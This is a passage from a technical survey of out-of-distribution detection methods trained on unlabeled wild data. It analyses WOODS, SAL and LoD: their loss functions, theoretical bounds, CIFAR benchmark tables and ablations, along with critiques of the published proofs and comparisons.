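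The tolerance makes the limit looser than α. The multiplier grows whenever the false alarm loss is above 0.05, but the penalty weight grows only when the loss is above 0.10. Katz-Samuels and colleagues plot the constraint over training and find that it settles at its limit within the tolerance. The sigmoid loss also differs from the false alarm rate. Each familiar input that the detector rejects has a loss of at least 0.5, so an average loss of 0.05 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 10%, and a loss of 0.10 with one of up to 20%. FPR95 doesn't show this difference because it replaces the threshold at zero with a new one. A deployer who kept the trained threshold would need to measure the false alarm rate separately.

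Training on batches is also an approximation, because a batch of 128 images gives a noisy estimate of the violation. Since ψ is convex in $u$, this noise makes the average batch loss overestimate the true loss. On the upper branch the excess is β/2 times the variance of the estimate. For an average loss of 0.1 this variance is at most 0.0007, so the excess is negligible unless the penalty weight has grown very large. A more serious problem is that the standard theory of the method assumes convex functions, and a neural network's loss is not convex. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the limits hold at the end of training, though the experiments found that they do.

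### Proposition 3.1

Katz-Samuels and colleagues extend the 2010 theorem from counts to the sigmoid loss. Their Proposition 3.1 considers the network that solves the constrained problem on the available samples, with a small tolerance on the limits, and compares it with the best network that knowledge of the true distributions could give. With high probability:

- its loss on unknown inputs exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant times $(\varepsilon_n+\varepsilon_m)/\pi$,
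- its false alarm loss exceeds α by at most a constant times $\varepsilon_n$,
- its classification loss exceeds τ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon_n$.

As before, $n$ and $m$ are the sizes of the labeled and wild samples, and dividing by π makes the bound looser when novelties are rare. The proof follows the argument of Blanchard and colleagues almost line by line. The step that could fail for a general loss is the identity between wild loss and miss loss, which holds here because the sigmoid is symmetric.

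The result covers only classifiers with two classes, whereas the experiments use ten and a hundred. It also assumes that the two tasks don't conflict, because it requires a network with both the lowest possible detection loss and a classification loss within τ. Finally, it describes the exact solution of the constrained problem, which gradient descent on a deep network may not find.

The error terms are the largest difficulty. Each $\varepsilon_k$ has two parts:

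$$\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(6/\delta)}{k}} + 2\times\text{(Rademacher complexity)}$$

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The square root is harmless. For δ = 0.05 and 25,000 examples it is 0.020, so the two samples together contribute 0.39 at π = 0.1, before the unspecified constant. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the networks in the set can match random plus and minus signs attached to the data. For simple models it shrinks as the data grow. But deep networks can memorize random labels, and a set of networks that matched any pattern of signs with outputs of ±1 would have a complexity of 1 at every sample size. The bound would then exceed 40, for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

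Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this and offer three reasons why the networks they train are less flexible than that. Weight decay penalizes large weights, fine-tuning with a small learning rate keeps the network near its starting point, and, they conjecture, the need to classify well restricts the detector. They do not estimate the complexity for any network. The proposition is best read as showing that the sigmoid loss is a sound replacement for the counts, and it gives no usable guarantee for a Wide ResNet.

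### Results on matched outliers

The main experiment is the matched test on CIFAR-100 with π = 0.1. The figures are FPR95 in percent for each outlier collection, except in the last column, which gives classification accuracy. Among the methods that use only ID data, the Mahalanobis detector has the lowest average FPR95. It scores an input by its distance from the familiar classes in the network's internal features.

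| Method | SVHN | LSUN-Resize | LSUN-Crop | Textures | Places365 | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (ID only) | 57.52 | 21.23 | 91.18 | 39.39 | 88.83 | 59.63 | 75.96 |
| OE | 1.57 | 0.93 | 3.83 | 27.89 | 60.24 | 18.89 | 71.65 |
| Energy version of OE | 1.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 | 37.26 | 54.67 | 19.72 | 73.46 |
| WOODS | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 17.92 | 37.90 | 11.53 | 74.79 |
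| WOODS-alt | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 9.12 | 29.58 | 7.80 | 75.22 |

WOODS misses 11.53% of unknown images on average, compared with 18.89% for OE. Of the 7.36-point gain, 6.46 points come from Textures and Places365, the two collections where OE did poorly. On the other three, every method that uses wild data already misses fewer than 4%. WOODS loses only about one point of classification accuracy, while OE loses more than four, so the limit τ seems to work as intended. On CIFAR-10, WOODS also has a lower average FPR95 than OE, 3.77% compared with 7.38%, and it keeps the original classifier's full accuracy of 94.84%.

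The 48-point gap to the Mahalanobis detector is weak evidence that the constraints help, since OE closes 41 of those points without any constraints. Most of the gap comes from having seen the same kind of outlier in training.

The setup may overstate the performance of all the methods that use wild data. They start from a network pre-trained on CIFAR, and the description does not restrict that pre-training to the labeled half of the images. If it covered all 50,000, the network had already learned the familiar images in the wild pool with their labels. In deployment, familiar inputs are new to the network, which tends to be less confident on new images than on its training images. A detector could then accept fewer wild inputs partly by rejecting familiar ones just because the network is less confident on them.

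### WOODS-alt

WOODS-alt keeps the two limits and the training loop but replaces the energy score with the output of a small separate network. This network has one hidden layer of 300 units, takes the output of the classifier's last internal layer as input, and produces a single number $g$, which is high for unknown inputs. WOODS-alt also replaces the sigmoid with the hinge loss, which is $\max(1-g,0)$ for a wild input and $\max(1+g,0)$ for a labeled one.

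The hinge loss has the lowest average FPR95 in the table, 7.80%, although the theory does not cover it. The proof needs the wild and labeled terms for a familiar input to sum to a constant, but with the hinge loss they sum to 2 only when the score lies between −1 and 1. At a score of −3, for example, the wild term is 4 and the labeled term is 0. The wild loss is then no longer a constant plus π times the miss loss.

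WOODS-alt's advantage over WOODS also depends on the measure. Their average AUROC is nearly the same, 97.43% for WOODS-alt and 97.45% for WOODS. On Places365, WOODS-alt has the better FPR95 but the worse AUROC, 90.60% against 91.22%. It rejects more unknown images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, but separates the two groups less well across all thresholds. A user who needed a different false alarm rate might prefer WOODS.

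Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect WOODS-alt to do worse than WOODS on unmatched outliers. The energy score detects unknown inputs reasonably well before any training on outliers, so WOODS starts with a sensible general detector and refines it on the wild data. The extra network in WOODS-alt learns to detect outliers only from those in the wild data, and without them it would do no better than random guessing. The researchers write that some of their experiments confirmed this but don't give the figures, and they leave WOODS-alt out of the experiments, discussed later, in which the outlier source changes.

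### How the advantage depends on π

Katz-Samuels and colleagues ran WOODS at the same five values of π as OE, again with 300K Random Images in the pool. The table lists the matched FPR95, in percent, for both methods.

| π | WOODS, CIFAR-100 | OE, CIFAR-100 | WOODS, CIFAR-10 | OE, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.48 | 75.33 | 24.39 | 33.69 |
| 0.1 | 55.51 | 72.18 | 19.82 | 30.69 |
| 0.2 | 49.87 | 65.40 | 15.98 | 24.94 |
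| 0.5 | 45.00 | 53.70 | 11.82 | 16.32 |
| 1.0 | 45.61 | 44.29 | 10.01 | 10.43 |

On CIFAR-100, WOODS leads OE by 16.7 points at π = 0.1 and by 8.7 at π = 0.5. At π = 1, where the wild pool contains only outliers, OE is 1.3 points better, which is within the 3.0-point standard error for WOODS. This fits the weighting argument. When the wild pool contains no familiar images, any positive weight on the false alarm loss is enough to protect familiar images, so adjusting the weight doesn't help. WOODS's lead also narrows to 12.9 points at π = 0.05, where a batch of 128 wild images holds only about six unknown ones.

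The energy version of OE is a closer comparison to WOODS than OE itself because it uses the same score as WOODS. Like OE, it combines its losses with a fixed weight. At π = 0.1 its FPR95 is 64.24%, about halfway between those of OE and WOODS. Roughly half of WOODS's improvement over OE on this test therefore comes from the energy score, and the other half from the constraints together with the sigmoid loss. At π = 1 the energy version is slightly better than WOODS, with an FPR95 of 43.42%.

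The absolute error rates matter as much as the ranking. At the default π of 0.1, WOODS misses 11.53% of unknown images on average over the five narrow collections and 55.51% when the unknown images are a varied scrape from the web. Both are matched tests, so WOODS had already learned from the right source of unknown images. Unknown inputs in a real deployment may resemble either case, and if they are varied, a detector that accepts more than half of them is a weak safeguard. Deployed systems may also have a higher share of unknown inputs than 0.1. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* assumed a share of about 0.5 when it ran WOODS on plant images.

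### Tuning without clean outliers

WOODS needs no clean outliers for training, but its developers used some to choose its settings. In a matched test, 70% of the outlier collection goes to training and validation, and 30% of that share is validation data. With house numbers, for example, this split gave the developers about a fifth of all the images as known outliers from the same source used in the test, and a deployer would have no such images.

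Choosing settings with clean outliers probably has a modest effect on the comparison between methods. OE and its energy version were tuned the same way, each over three weights, while WOODS had the small advantage of six combinations of γ and step size to choose from. The absolute figures are more of a concern, because a deployer who chose settings without clean outliers could end up with a worse combination, and the published results do not show how much worse it would be.

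Katz-Samuels and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix, where they describe a way to choose settings with only held-out ID data and held-out wild data. The method trains one model for each setting, sets each model's threshold so that it accepts 95% of the held-out ID inputs, and keeps the model that accepts the fewest held-out wild inputs. This applies the 2010 rule to a short list of trained models instead of to the weights of a network, and the same theorem guarantees that the choice approaches the best model on the list as the held-out samples grow. The theorem's condition also holds more easily here, because each model gives a continuous score and moving its threshold can produce any false alarm rate, provided that the ID data have a density.

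The theorem fits this use better than it fits training. The list of candidates is short, so the complexity term is small, and there is no difficult optimization problem to solve. The drawback is again the factor π. At π = 0.1, if two settings have miss rates 5 points apart, their counts differ by only about 38 out of 7,500 held-out wild images. If the two detectors disagree on 5% of those images, chance alone produces a difference with a standard deviation of about 19, and errors in placing the two thresholds add to that noise. The procedure could separate good settings from bad ones, but it would often rank two similar ones wrongly, which matters less. The appendix gives a proof for the procedure but no experiment, and the reported results rely on clean outliers.

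*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), which extends WOODS to wild data in which some familiar inputs look different, calls the lack of a clean validation set a major challenge. It chooses the energy margin, a setting of its own, by tracking the share of an unlabeled wild validation set that the detector rejects. As the margin grows, that share drops because the detector stops rejecting altered images of known classes and rejects mainly images of unknown classes. A lower share is a good sign here, whereas the rule in the WOODS appendix is to look for the highest share. The two rules conflict because half of the pool in this experiment consists of corrupted images of known classes. The model that accepts the least wild data may simply be the one that best detects corruption, as in the earlier example of blurred photographs.

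*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) claims that nobody had formally treated the tuning of detectors without held-out OOD data, or systematically compared the simple solutions. The appendix by Katz-Samuels and colleagues arguably does treat the problem formally, though only for developers who have wild data. Some simple solutions use substitutes for the missing outliers, such as images of Gaussian noise, or ID images with small changes computed to mislead the classifier. But developers must then tune the strength of the noise or the changes, and the right strength depends on what the real outliers look like.

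## SAL: filtering candidate outliers by their gradients

WOODS trains on the whole wild pool and relies on constraints to offset the familiar images in it. SAL (short for "Separate And Learn") removes most of those images first. Du and colleagues score each wild input by how strongly its gradient would change the classifier's weights, keep the highest-scoring ones as candidate outliers, and train a detector to distinguish the candidates from the labeled data.

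### The filter, step by step

The gradient of the loss on one input has one entry per weight, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. An input that the network fits well has a gradient near zero. Computing the loss requires a label, and wild inputs have none, so SAL uses the classifier's predicted label.

1. Train the classifier on the labeled ID data with the usual loss.
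2. Compute the gradient for each labeled input, using its true label, and average these gradients. The average, $\bar\nabla$, is the reference gradient.
3. For each wild input $\tilde x_i$, compute the gradient under the predicted label and subtract $\bar\nabla$. Call the result $g_i$.
4. Find the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, for which the sum of $\langle g_i, v\rangle^2$ over all wild inputs is largest. This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the $g_i$.
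5. Give each wild input the score $s_i = \langle g_i, v\rangle^2$, the squared length of its projection onto that direction.
6. Choose a threshold $T$ below which most labeled inputs score, for example 95% of them. The wild inputs that score above $T$ are the candidate outliers.

Du and colleagues compute gradients only for the weights of the network's penultimate layer. When there are many classes, they use a separate reference gradient and direction for each predicted class. Using one direction for all classes barely changes the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (1.73% instead of 1.88%).

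The gradient for the last layer has length $\lVert p - e\rVert \cdot \lVert h\rVert$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, $e$ has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ holds the features that enter the layer. With two classes, this is $0.014\lVert h\rVert$ at a confidence of 0.99 and $0.57\lVert h\rVert$ at a confidence of 0.6. In earlier layers, too, the gradient shrinks as confidence rises. The filter, like the confidence score, can therefore miss outliers that the network classifies confidently. The house number that Liu and colleagues' network classified with a confidence of 0.99 would have a small gradient, and the filter could catch it only because familiar photographs usually have even smaller gradients.

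### An example with five gradients

Suppose a network has only two weights, the reference gradient is (0.1, −0.1), and the wild pool holds three familiar inputs (A, B and C) and two unknown ones (D and E). C is an image that is hard for the classifier.

| Input | Gradient | After subtraction | Squared length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.2, 0.0) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| B, familiar | (0.1, −0.4) | (0.0, −0.3) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
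| C, familiar but hard | (−0.7, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.9) | 1.45 | 0.01 |
| D, unknown | (2.1, 0.9) | (2.0, 1.0) | 5.00 | 4.45 |
| E, unknown | (1.1, 1.9) | (1.0, 2.0) | 5.00 | 4.55 |

The direction with the largest sum of squared projections is about (0.70, 0.72), halfway between D and E. D's projection is 2.0 × 0.70 + 1.0 × 0.72, or about 2.11, and its square is 4.45. A threshold of 0.5 selects only D and E. C shows why SAL projects the gradients instead of measuring their length. Its gradient is long but points in a different direction from those of the unknown inputs, so its score is close to zero.

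This works only if the unknown inputs determine the top direction. If the pool held ten inputs like C instead of one, that direction would turn to about (0.61, −0.80). Each C would then score 1.44, E would score 0.97 and D 0.18, so the filter would rank the hard familiar inputs above both unknown ones.

As a rough rule, when familiar and unknown gradients vary along perpendicular directions, the top singular vector aligns with the unknown gradients if they are more than $\sqrt{(1-\pi)/\pi}$ times as long as the familiar ones. That factor is 3 at π = 0.1, 4.4 at π = 0.05 and about 10 at π = 0.01.

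A single direction can also miss a second kind of unknown input. If an unknown input with a gradient of (1.5, −1.5) after subtraction were added to the original pool, it would score only 0.01, even with the direction recomputed. When Du and colleagues averaged the scores over several singular vectors, FPR95 on Textures rose steadily from 5.73% with one vector to 7.78% with six. But all the unknown inputs in that test came from Textures, so it does not show how the filter handles a pool with unknown inputs from several sources.

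They also ran the filter on simulated two-dimensional data, with three clusters of familiar points and a pool in which a tenth of the points were unknown. The unknown points surrounded the clusters in one simulation and formed a single distant group in the other. The candidate sets contained 8.4% and 6.4% familiar points, respectively. The share is much higher on photographs, as the filtering errors below show.

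### Training the detector

The detector $g_\theta$ is one extra linear layer on the classifier's penultimate features. Its output should be positive for labeled inputs and negative for candidates. The training loss is the classification loss plus 10 times the sum of the average sigmoid loss on labeled inputs and the average sigmoid loss on candidates. Training starts from the classifier's weights and lasts 100 epochs.

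Unlike WOODS, SAL has no limit on false alarms and no multipliers, and the notation of the WOODS section shows why it can do without them. If a share $c$ of the candidates is familiar, and these are typical familiar inputs, the detection loss is

$$F + (1-c)M + c(1-F) = (1-c)(F+M) + c$$

where $F$ and $M$ are again the average sigmoid losses on familiar and unknown inputs. Contamination shrinks the useful part of the loss but does not change which detector minimizes it. Training on the unfiltered pool at π = 0.1 would leave that part with a weight of 0.1. With a candidate set that is one-third familiar, the weight is about 0.67. The familiar inputs that pass the filter are not typical, however, and this affects the results in a way that FPR95 hides.

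### What Theorem 1 bounds

Let $e_{\text{in}}$ be the share of familiar wild inputs that the filter wrongly picks as candidates, and $e_{\text{out}}$ the share of unknown ones that it leaves out. Theorem 1 gives, with a probability of at least 0.9,

$$e_{\text{in}} \le \frac{8\beta_1 R^*}{T} + O\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\pi)m}}\Big)$$

$$e_{\text{out}} \le \delta(T) + O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{d}{\pi^2 n}}\Big) + O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\max\{d,\,A^2/\pi^2\}}{\pi^2(1-\pi)m}}\Big)$$

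with

$$\delta(T) = \frac{\max\{0,\;1 - A/\pi\}}{1 - T/s_{\max}}, \qquad A = 0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2 - 8\beta_1 R^*$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of labeled and wild inputs, and $d$ is the number of weights. $R^*$, the optimal ID risk, is the lowest expected classification loss that any setting of the weights can achieve. $\beta_1$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights change, and is unrelated to the penalty weights of WOODS. $s_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the score, η is a number between 0 and 1 that can be chosen freely in the proof, and ζ measures how far apart the average gradients of the wild data and the ID data are.

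The bound on $e_{\text{in}}$ uses the fact that, for a smooth loss, the squared length of the gradient is at most $2\beta_1$ times the loss. The predicted label always has the lowest loss, so a low loss under the true label guarantees a small gradient under the predicted one. This limits the average score of familiar inputs to about $8\beta_1 R^*$. By Markov's inequality, the share of familiar inputs that score above $T$ is at most their average score divided by $T$. If the average were 0.02 and $T$ were 0.5, at most 4% of familiar inputs would score above $T$.

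The proof for the unknown inputs starts from the average score of the whole pool, which is at least about $\zeta^2$. Familiar inputs contribute little to this average, so the unknown inputs, which make up a share $\pi$ of the pool, must have an average score of at least $A/\pi$. Because no score exceeds $s_{\max}$, a high average means that few unknown inputs can score below $T$.

The first term of the bound on $e_{\text{in}}$ does not depend on π, and the last term grows as π rises because fewer familiar inputs remain in the pool to average over. The sampling terms for $e_{\text{out}}$ grow when π is near zero, through the factor $1/\pi^2$, and when it is near one, through $1/(1-\pi)$. Du and colleagues therefore expect $e_{\text{out}}$ to fall and then rise as π increases. The predicted rise comes partly from how the proof bounds the error. One step multiplies the sampling error of the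 familiar gradients by the share of familiar inputs, 1 − π, and the next step drops that factor. If the proof kept the factor, the part of the error that comes from averaging over familiar wild inputs would vanish at π = 1.

The sampling terms are too large for the bounds to be informative about the experiments. A Wide ResNet-40-2 has about 2.2 million weights ($d$) and the labeled set has 25,000 images ($n$), so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 9.4, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem also requires $n$ to be at least a constant times $d$, which fails here unless the constant is tiny.

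### Testing the key condition

With unlimited data, the sampling terms vanish and $\delta(T)$ is the main error for unknown inputs. Theorem 2 gives two ways to make it small. If $A$ is at least $(1-\epsilon)\pi$, then $\delta(T)$ is at most $\epsilon/(1-T/s_{\max})$. It is exactly zero if

$$\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta_1 R^*} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}$$

Du and colleagues define the discrepancy as the distance between the average gradients of the ID data and the wild data, both computed with predicted labels. Wild data satisfy the definition for a given ζ if this distance is greater than ζ for every setting of the weights whose classification risk is low enough.

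A consequence that they do not draw follows directly from the mixture formula. The wild average is $(1-\pi)$ times the ID average plus π times the OOD average, so its distance from the ID average is exactly $\pi D$, where $D$ is the distance between the ID and OOD averages. ζ must therefore be smaller than $\pi D$. Even with $R^*$ at zero, the condition then requires

$$D > \frac{1.011}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

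which is 1.4 at π = 0.5, 3.2 at π = 0.1, 4.5 at π = 0.05 and 10.1 at π = 0.01. The rarer the novelties, the more their gradients must differ from familiar ones.

Du and colleagues measured ζ with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Textures as the outliers, and report that it easily meets the condition. The table compares their values with $\pi \times 4.18$, the largest ζ that the definition allows if $D$ is 4.18, the value measured at π = 1. $D$ should be the same in every row, because the classifier that supplies the gradients trains only on labeled data.

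| π | Reported ζ | π × 4.18 | Required, with $R^*$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.49 | 2.09 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 3.86 | 3.76 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 4.18 | 4.18 | 1.01 |

The reported values of ζ lie almost on a straight line, but the line reaches about 0.74 at π = 0, where it should reach zero. Even a pool without unknown inputs would apparently differ from the labeled data. This may be because the network has trained on the labeled images but not on the familiar wild ones, which would therefore have larger gradients. Sampling noise could also contribute. Whatever the cause, most of the ζ reported at small π does not come from unknown inputs. If we count only the part that does, the condition holds narrowly at π = 0.1 and fails at π = 0.05.

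The check has two other weaknesses. ζ has to hold for every low-risk setting of the weights, so measuring one trained network gives only an upper limit on ζ. The check also drops the term with $R^*$, on the grounds that the optimal risk of a network with more weights than training examples can be close to zero. At π = 0.1, the reported ζ would still pass with that term included only if $\beta_1 R^*$ were below about 0.018, or below about 0.0003 with the stricter value of 0.42.

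The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images is about 74%. Under cross-entropy, each misclassified image has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the average test loss is at least 0.18. If $\beta_1$ is 1, 0.18 is ten times the looser limit. $R^*$ is defined for the best possible weights rather than the trained ones, so it could be smaller than 0.18, but the experiments give no evidence that it is close to zero.

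### A missing division in the proof

Rescaling the loss can also make the condition easier to meet without improving the filter. If a developer multiplies the classification loss by 10, every gradient becomes ten times longer, and the scores and the threshold all become 100 times higher, so the filter picks exactly the same inputs. But ζ becomes ten times larger while $1.011\sqrt{\pi}$ stays the same, so the condition is easier to meet.

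The cause appears to be a slip in step 4 of the proof of Theorem 1, which divides the scores by $s_{\max}$ so that they lie between 0 and 1 but does not divide their average, $A/\pi$, by the same number. If the average is also divided by $s_{\max}$, the last term of the condition becomes $1.011\sqrt{\pi\, s_{\max}}$, which grows with the gradients as it should.

The corrected condition is much harder to meet. It would bring the main error to zero only if the unknown inputs had the highest possible average score. With the paper's constants, no gradient is longer than $\sqrt{s_{\max}/2}$, so $D$ is at most $\sqrt{2 s_{\max}}$ and ζ is below $\pi\sqrt{2 s_{\max}}$. The corrected condition can then hold only if π is above about 0.51. At π = 0.1, the corrected $\delta(T)$ is at least 0.80, so even with unlimited data the theorem would not rule out the filter missing four in five unknown inputs.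 In practice, the filter misses far fewer.

The bound is this weak because the proof replaces an average of squares with the square of an average. If one input in ten has a projection of 1 and the rest have 0, the average of the squares is 0.1 and the square of the average is 0.01. The proof uses the smaller number, so the bound loses a factor of π.

### The bound on the detector

Theorem 3 carries the filtering errors over to the trained detector. Its risk is the expected detection loss on ID inputs plus that on OOD inputs. With a probability of at least 0.89,

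$$\text{risk}(\hat g) \le \min_{g}\,\text{risk}(g) + \frac{3.5L}{1-\delta(T)}\,\delta(T) + \frac{9(1-\pi)L\beta_1 R^*}{\pi\,(1-\delta(T))\,T} + \text{sampling terms}$$

where $L$ is the largest value the detection loss can take, which is 1 for the sigmoid. The term with $\delta(T)$ is the cost of the unknown inputs that the filter leaves out, since the candidates then represent only part of $P_{\text{out}}$. The term with $R^*$ is the cost of familiar inputs among the candidates. Its factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is the number of familiar inputs in the pool for each unknown one, which is 1 at π = 0.5, 9 at π = 0.1 and 99 at π = 0.01.

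If both filtering errors were zero and the samples unlimited, the detector would be as good as one trained on clean outliers. With the corrected value of 0.80 for $\delta(T)$, the second term of the bound alone is at least 14, but a risk made up of two sigmoid losses cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem is useful mainly for listing what can go wrong and how each problem scales with π, and the case for SAL rests on the experiments.

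### How pure the candidates are

Du and colleagues report both filtering errors for CIFAR-100 with Textures. Together with π, these determine the share of candidates that are really familiar inputs:

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,e_{\text{in}}}{(1-\pi)\,e_{\text{in}} + \pi\,(1-e_{\text{out}})}$$

All figures in the table are percentages except π. The fourth column comes from this formula, and the rest are the reported figures.

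| π | Familiar inputs picked ($e_{\text{in}}$) | Unknown inputs left out ($e_{\text{out}}$) | Familiar share of candidates | FPR95 of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 37 | 48 | 5.77 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 30 | 32 | 5.73 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 22 | 19 | 5.71 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 20 | 6 | 5.64 |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 23 | 3 | 5.79 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 26 | 1 | 5.88 |
| 1.0 | 4.8 | 29 | 0 | 5.92 |

At the default π of 0.1, a pool of 10,000 wild images contains 1,000 unknown ones. The filter selects 700 of them along with 333 familiar images, so about a third of the candidate outliers are familiar. At π = 0.05, nearly half are. If the error rates stayed at their π = 0.05 levels while π fell to 0.01, about 83% of the candidates would be familiar. CIFAR-10 is easier. At π = 0.1, the filter reportedly selects 1.8% of the familiar images and misses 17% of the unknown ones, so about 16% of the candidates are familiar.

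At π = 1 the pool contains no familiar inputs, so the 4.8% in that row's first error column must come from other images.

FPR95 stays between 5.64% and 5.92% as the share of candidates that are familiar falls from 48% to zero. This 0.28-point range is smaller than the ±0.34-point variation that Du and colleagues report for Textures at π = 0.1, so there is no real trend in the column.

The main reason is probably the metric. The familiar inputs that pass the filter are the ones with the highest scores, mostly images that are hard for the classifier. At π = 0.1 they make up 32% of the candidates but only 3.7% of the familiar inputs. For images of this type, the push toward rejection in the training loss is therefore 0.32/0.037, or nearly nine times, as strong as the push toward acceptance, so a well-trained detector will reject them. But FPR95 uses a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs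 anyway, so a detector can reject these 3.7% without affecting the metric. At every π in the table, the filter picks less than 5% of familiar inputs. At a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms, these rejections would probably hurt performance, but the published results do not include such a threshold.

The unknown inputs that the filter leaves out also matter little, because the detector still sees 63% to 80% of the texture photographs in the pool, and the test images come from the same collection. It learns from the network's features what textures look like, including those with small gradients. At π = 0.1 the filter misses 30% of the unknown images in the pool, but the detector trained on its output misses under 6% of new ones. The FPR95 is 5.92% even with perfectly pure candidates, which suggests that the remaining misses have little to do with contamination.

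SAL's results on Places365 are less stable. Its FPR95 is 6.21% at π = 0.05, 3.53% at 0.1, 1.27% at 0.5 and 2.79% at 0.9. Du and colleagues do not report filtering errors for this dataset.

### Results on matched outliers

On the shared benchmark with CIFAR-100 and π = 0.1, SAL has an average FPR95 of 1.88%. Du and colleagues compare this with 7.80% for "WOODS", but that figure is for WOODS-alt, and WOODS itself has an average of 11.53%. For CIFAR-10, where SAL reaches 0.71%, they quote the 3.77% of WOODS itself, although Katz-Samuels and colleagues report 2.76% for WOODS-alt. SAL therefore has a lower FPR95 than both variants on both datasets.

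The table shows FPR95 on CIFAR-100 in percent for WOODS-alt, SAL and three variants of SAL, with classification accuracy in the last column.

| Method | SVHN | LSUN-Resize | LSUN-Crop | Textures | Places365 | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS-alt | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 9.12 | 29.58 | 7.80 | 75.22 |
| SAL | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 5.73 | 3.53 | 1.88 | 73.71 |
| SAL with GradNorm filter | 1.08 | 5.16 | 0.51 | 50.39 | 62.07 | 23.84 | 73.89 |
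| SAL with random labels | 39.36 | 67.28 | 47.46 | 54.86 | 77.98 | 57.39 | 73.68 |
| SAL's filter score, no detector | 39.75 | 32.59 | 23.22 | 36.38 | 35.94 | 33.58 | 75.96 |

Places365, the hardest of the five collections, accounts for 5.21 points of SAL's 5.92-point lead over WOODS-alt. SAL's miss rate there is under 4%, compared with 30% for WOODS-alt.

SAL's classification accuracy is about 1.5 points lower than that of WOODS-alt, which was trained on the same number of labels. The difference is about twice the ±0.78 points that Du and colleagues report for SAL, so part of it may be due to chance.

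SAL also outperforms WOODS on average with other networks, though the margin varies. With ResNet-18, a standard image model, SAL's average FPR95 is 5.13% against 11.59% for WOODS, and with the deeper ResNet-34 it is 1.61% against 8.32%. SAL does worse than WOODS on LSUN-Resize with ResNet-18, at 4.87% against 2.95%. These are all matched tests. SAL's lead is smaller when the unknown inputs come from a source outside the wild pool, and its miss rates are much higher when the unknown inputs closely resemble the known classes. Later sections cover both cases.

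### What the ablations show

Replacing SAL's score with GradNorm, an older gradient score, raises the average FPR95 from 1.88% to 23.84%. GradNorm takes the gradient of the gap between the network's prediction and a uniform one, and measures its length without choosing a direction. The result is worse than that of OE, which gets 18.89% with no filter. A poor filter can therefore be worse than none, because it removes many of the unknown images and concentrates the wrong familiar ones.

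Replacing the predicted labels with random ones raises the average to 57.39%. With a hundred classes, a random label is wrong 99% of the time, so nearly every input has a large gradient, including photographs that the classifier recognizes with certainty. Familiar inputs therefore no longer stand out by their small gradients. The theory does not cover this case, because its bound on the gradients of familiar inputs requires a label with a low loss.

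The last row of the table gives results for using the filter score directly as the detector, without the training step. Its average FPR95 is 33.58%, versus 42.81% for the best method in the comparison that trains only on ID data. This comparison somewhat favors the filter score, because its direction $v$ is computed from data that include unknown inputs, which the other methods don't use. Training the detector lowers the average FPR95 to 1.88%, so most of SAL's final performance comes from that step.

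The wild inputs that score below the threshold can be added to the labeled data as extra familiar examples, but this lowers the average FPR95 only slightly, from 1.88% to 1.72%. The miss rate on SVHN rises from 0.07% to 1.23%, perhaps because the filter misses some of the house numbers, which are then treated as familiar.

Du and colleagues do not report results for SAL's training step on the whole unfiltered pool, with the same linear layer, sigmoid loss and weight of 10. The loss formula above implies that, with enough data, such a detector would find the same optimum, but with a weaker signal. Without this control, it is unclear how much of SAL's lead over WOODS comes from the gradient filter and how much from a different detector and loss.

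## Filters proposed since 2025: LoD, Medix and C-WOE

LoD and Medix reuse SAL's detector training and change only the rule that picks the candidate outliers, so their results help separate the filter's effect from the detector's. Two other methods from 2026 weight or resample the wild inputs instead of fixing a candidate set.

### LoD: calling every wild input a new class

In *LoD*, Chuanxing Geng and colleagues introduce loss-difference OOD detection (LoD), which trains a separate classifier only to filter the wild data.

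1. Give every wild input the same label, an extra class K+1. With a hundred known classes, this is class 101.
2. Train a classifier on the labeled and wild inputs together, with the usual cross-entropy loss. Each batch of 128 holds 96 labeled images and 32 wild ones, and training lasts 100 epochs.
3. Record the loss of each wild input throughout training and average it. The loss is low if the network gives class K+1 a high probability.
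4. Run K-means with two clusters on these averages. K-means finds two centers and assigns each value to the nearer one. The cluster with the lower losses becomes the candidate set.
5. Train SAL's detector on the labeled inputs and the candidates.

The label K+1 is correct for an unknown input but wrong for a familiar one. With K = 100, a wild photograph of an otter has the label 101, but the labeled otter photographs train the network to predict "otter", so the loss on the wild photograph stays high.

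Geng and colleagues explain the method through research on noisy labels, which found that networks fit correct labels first and memorize wrong ones later. The ratio argument from 2010 gives a simpler explanation. Training minimizes the average loss on labeled inputs plus the average loss on wild ones, and the best possible network gives class K+1 the probability

$$p_{K+1}(x) = \frac{P_{\text{wild}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)+P_{\text{wild}}(x)}$$

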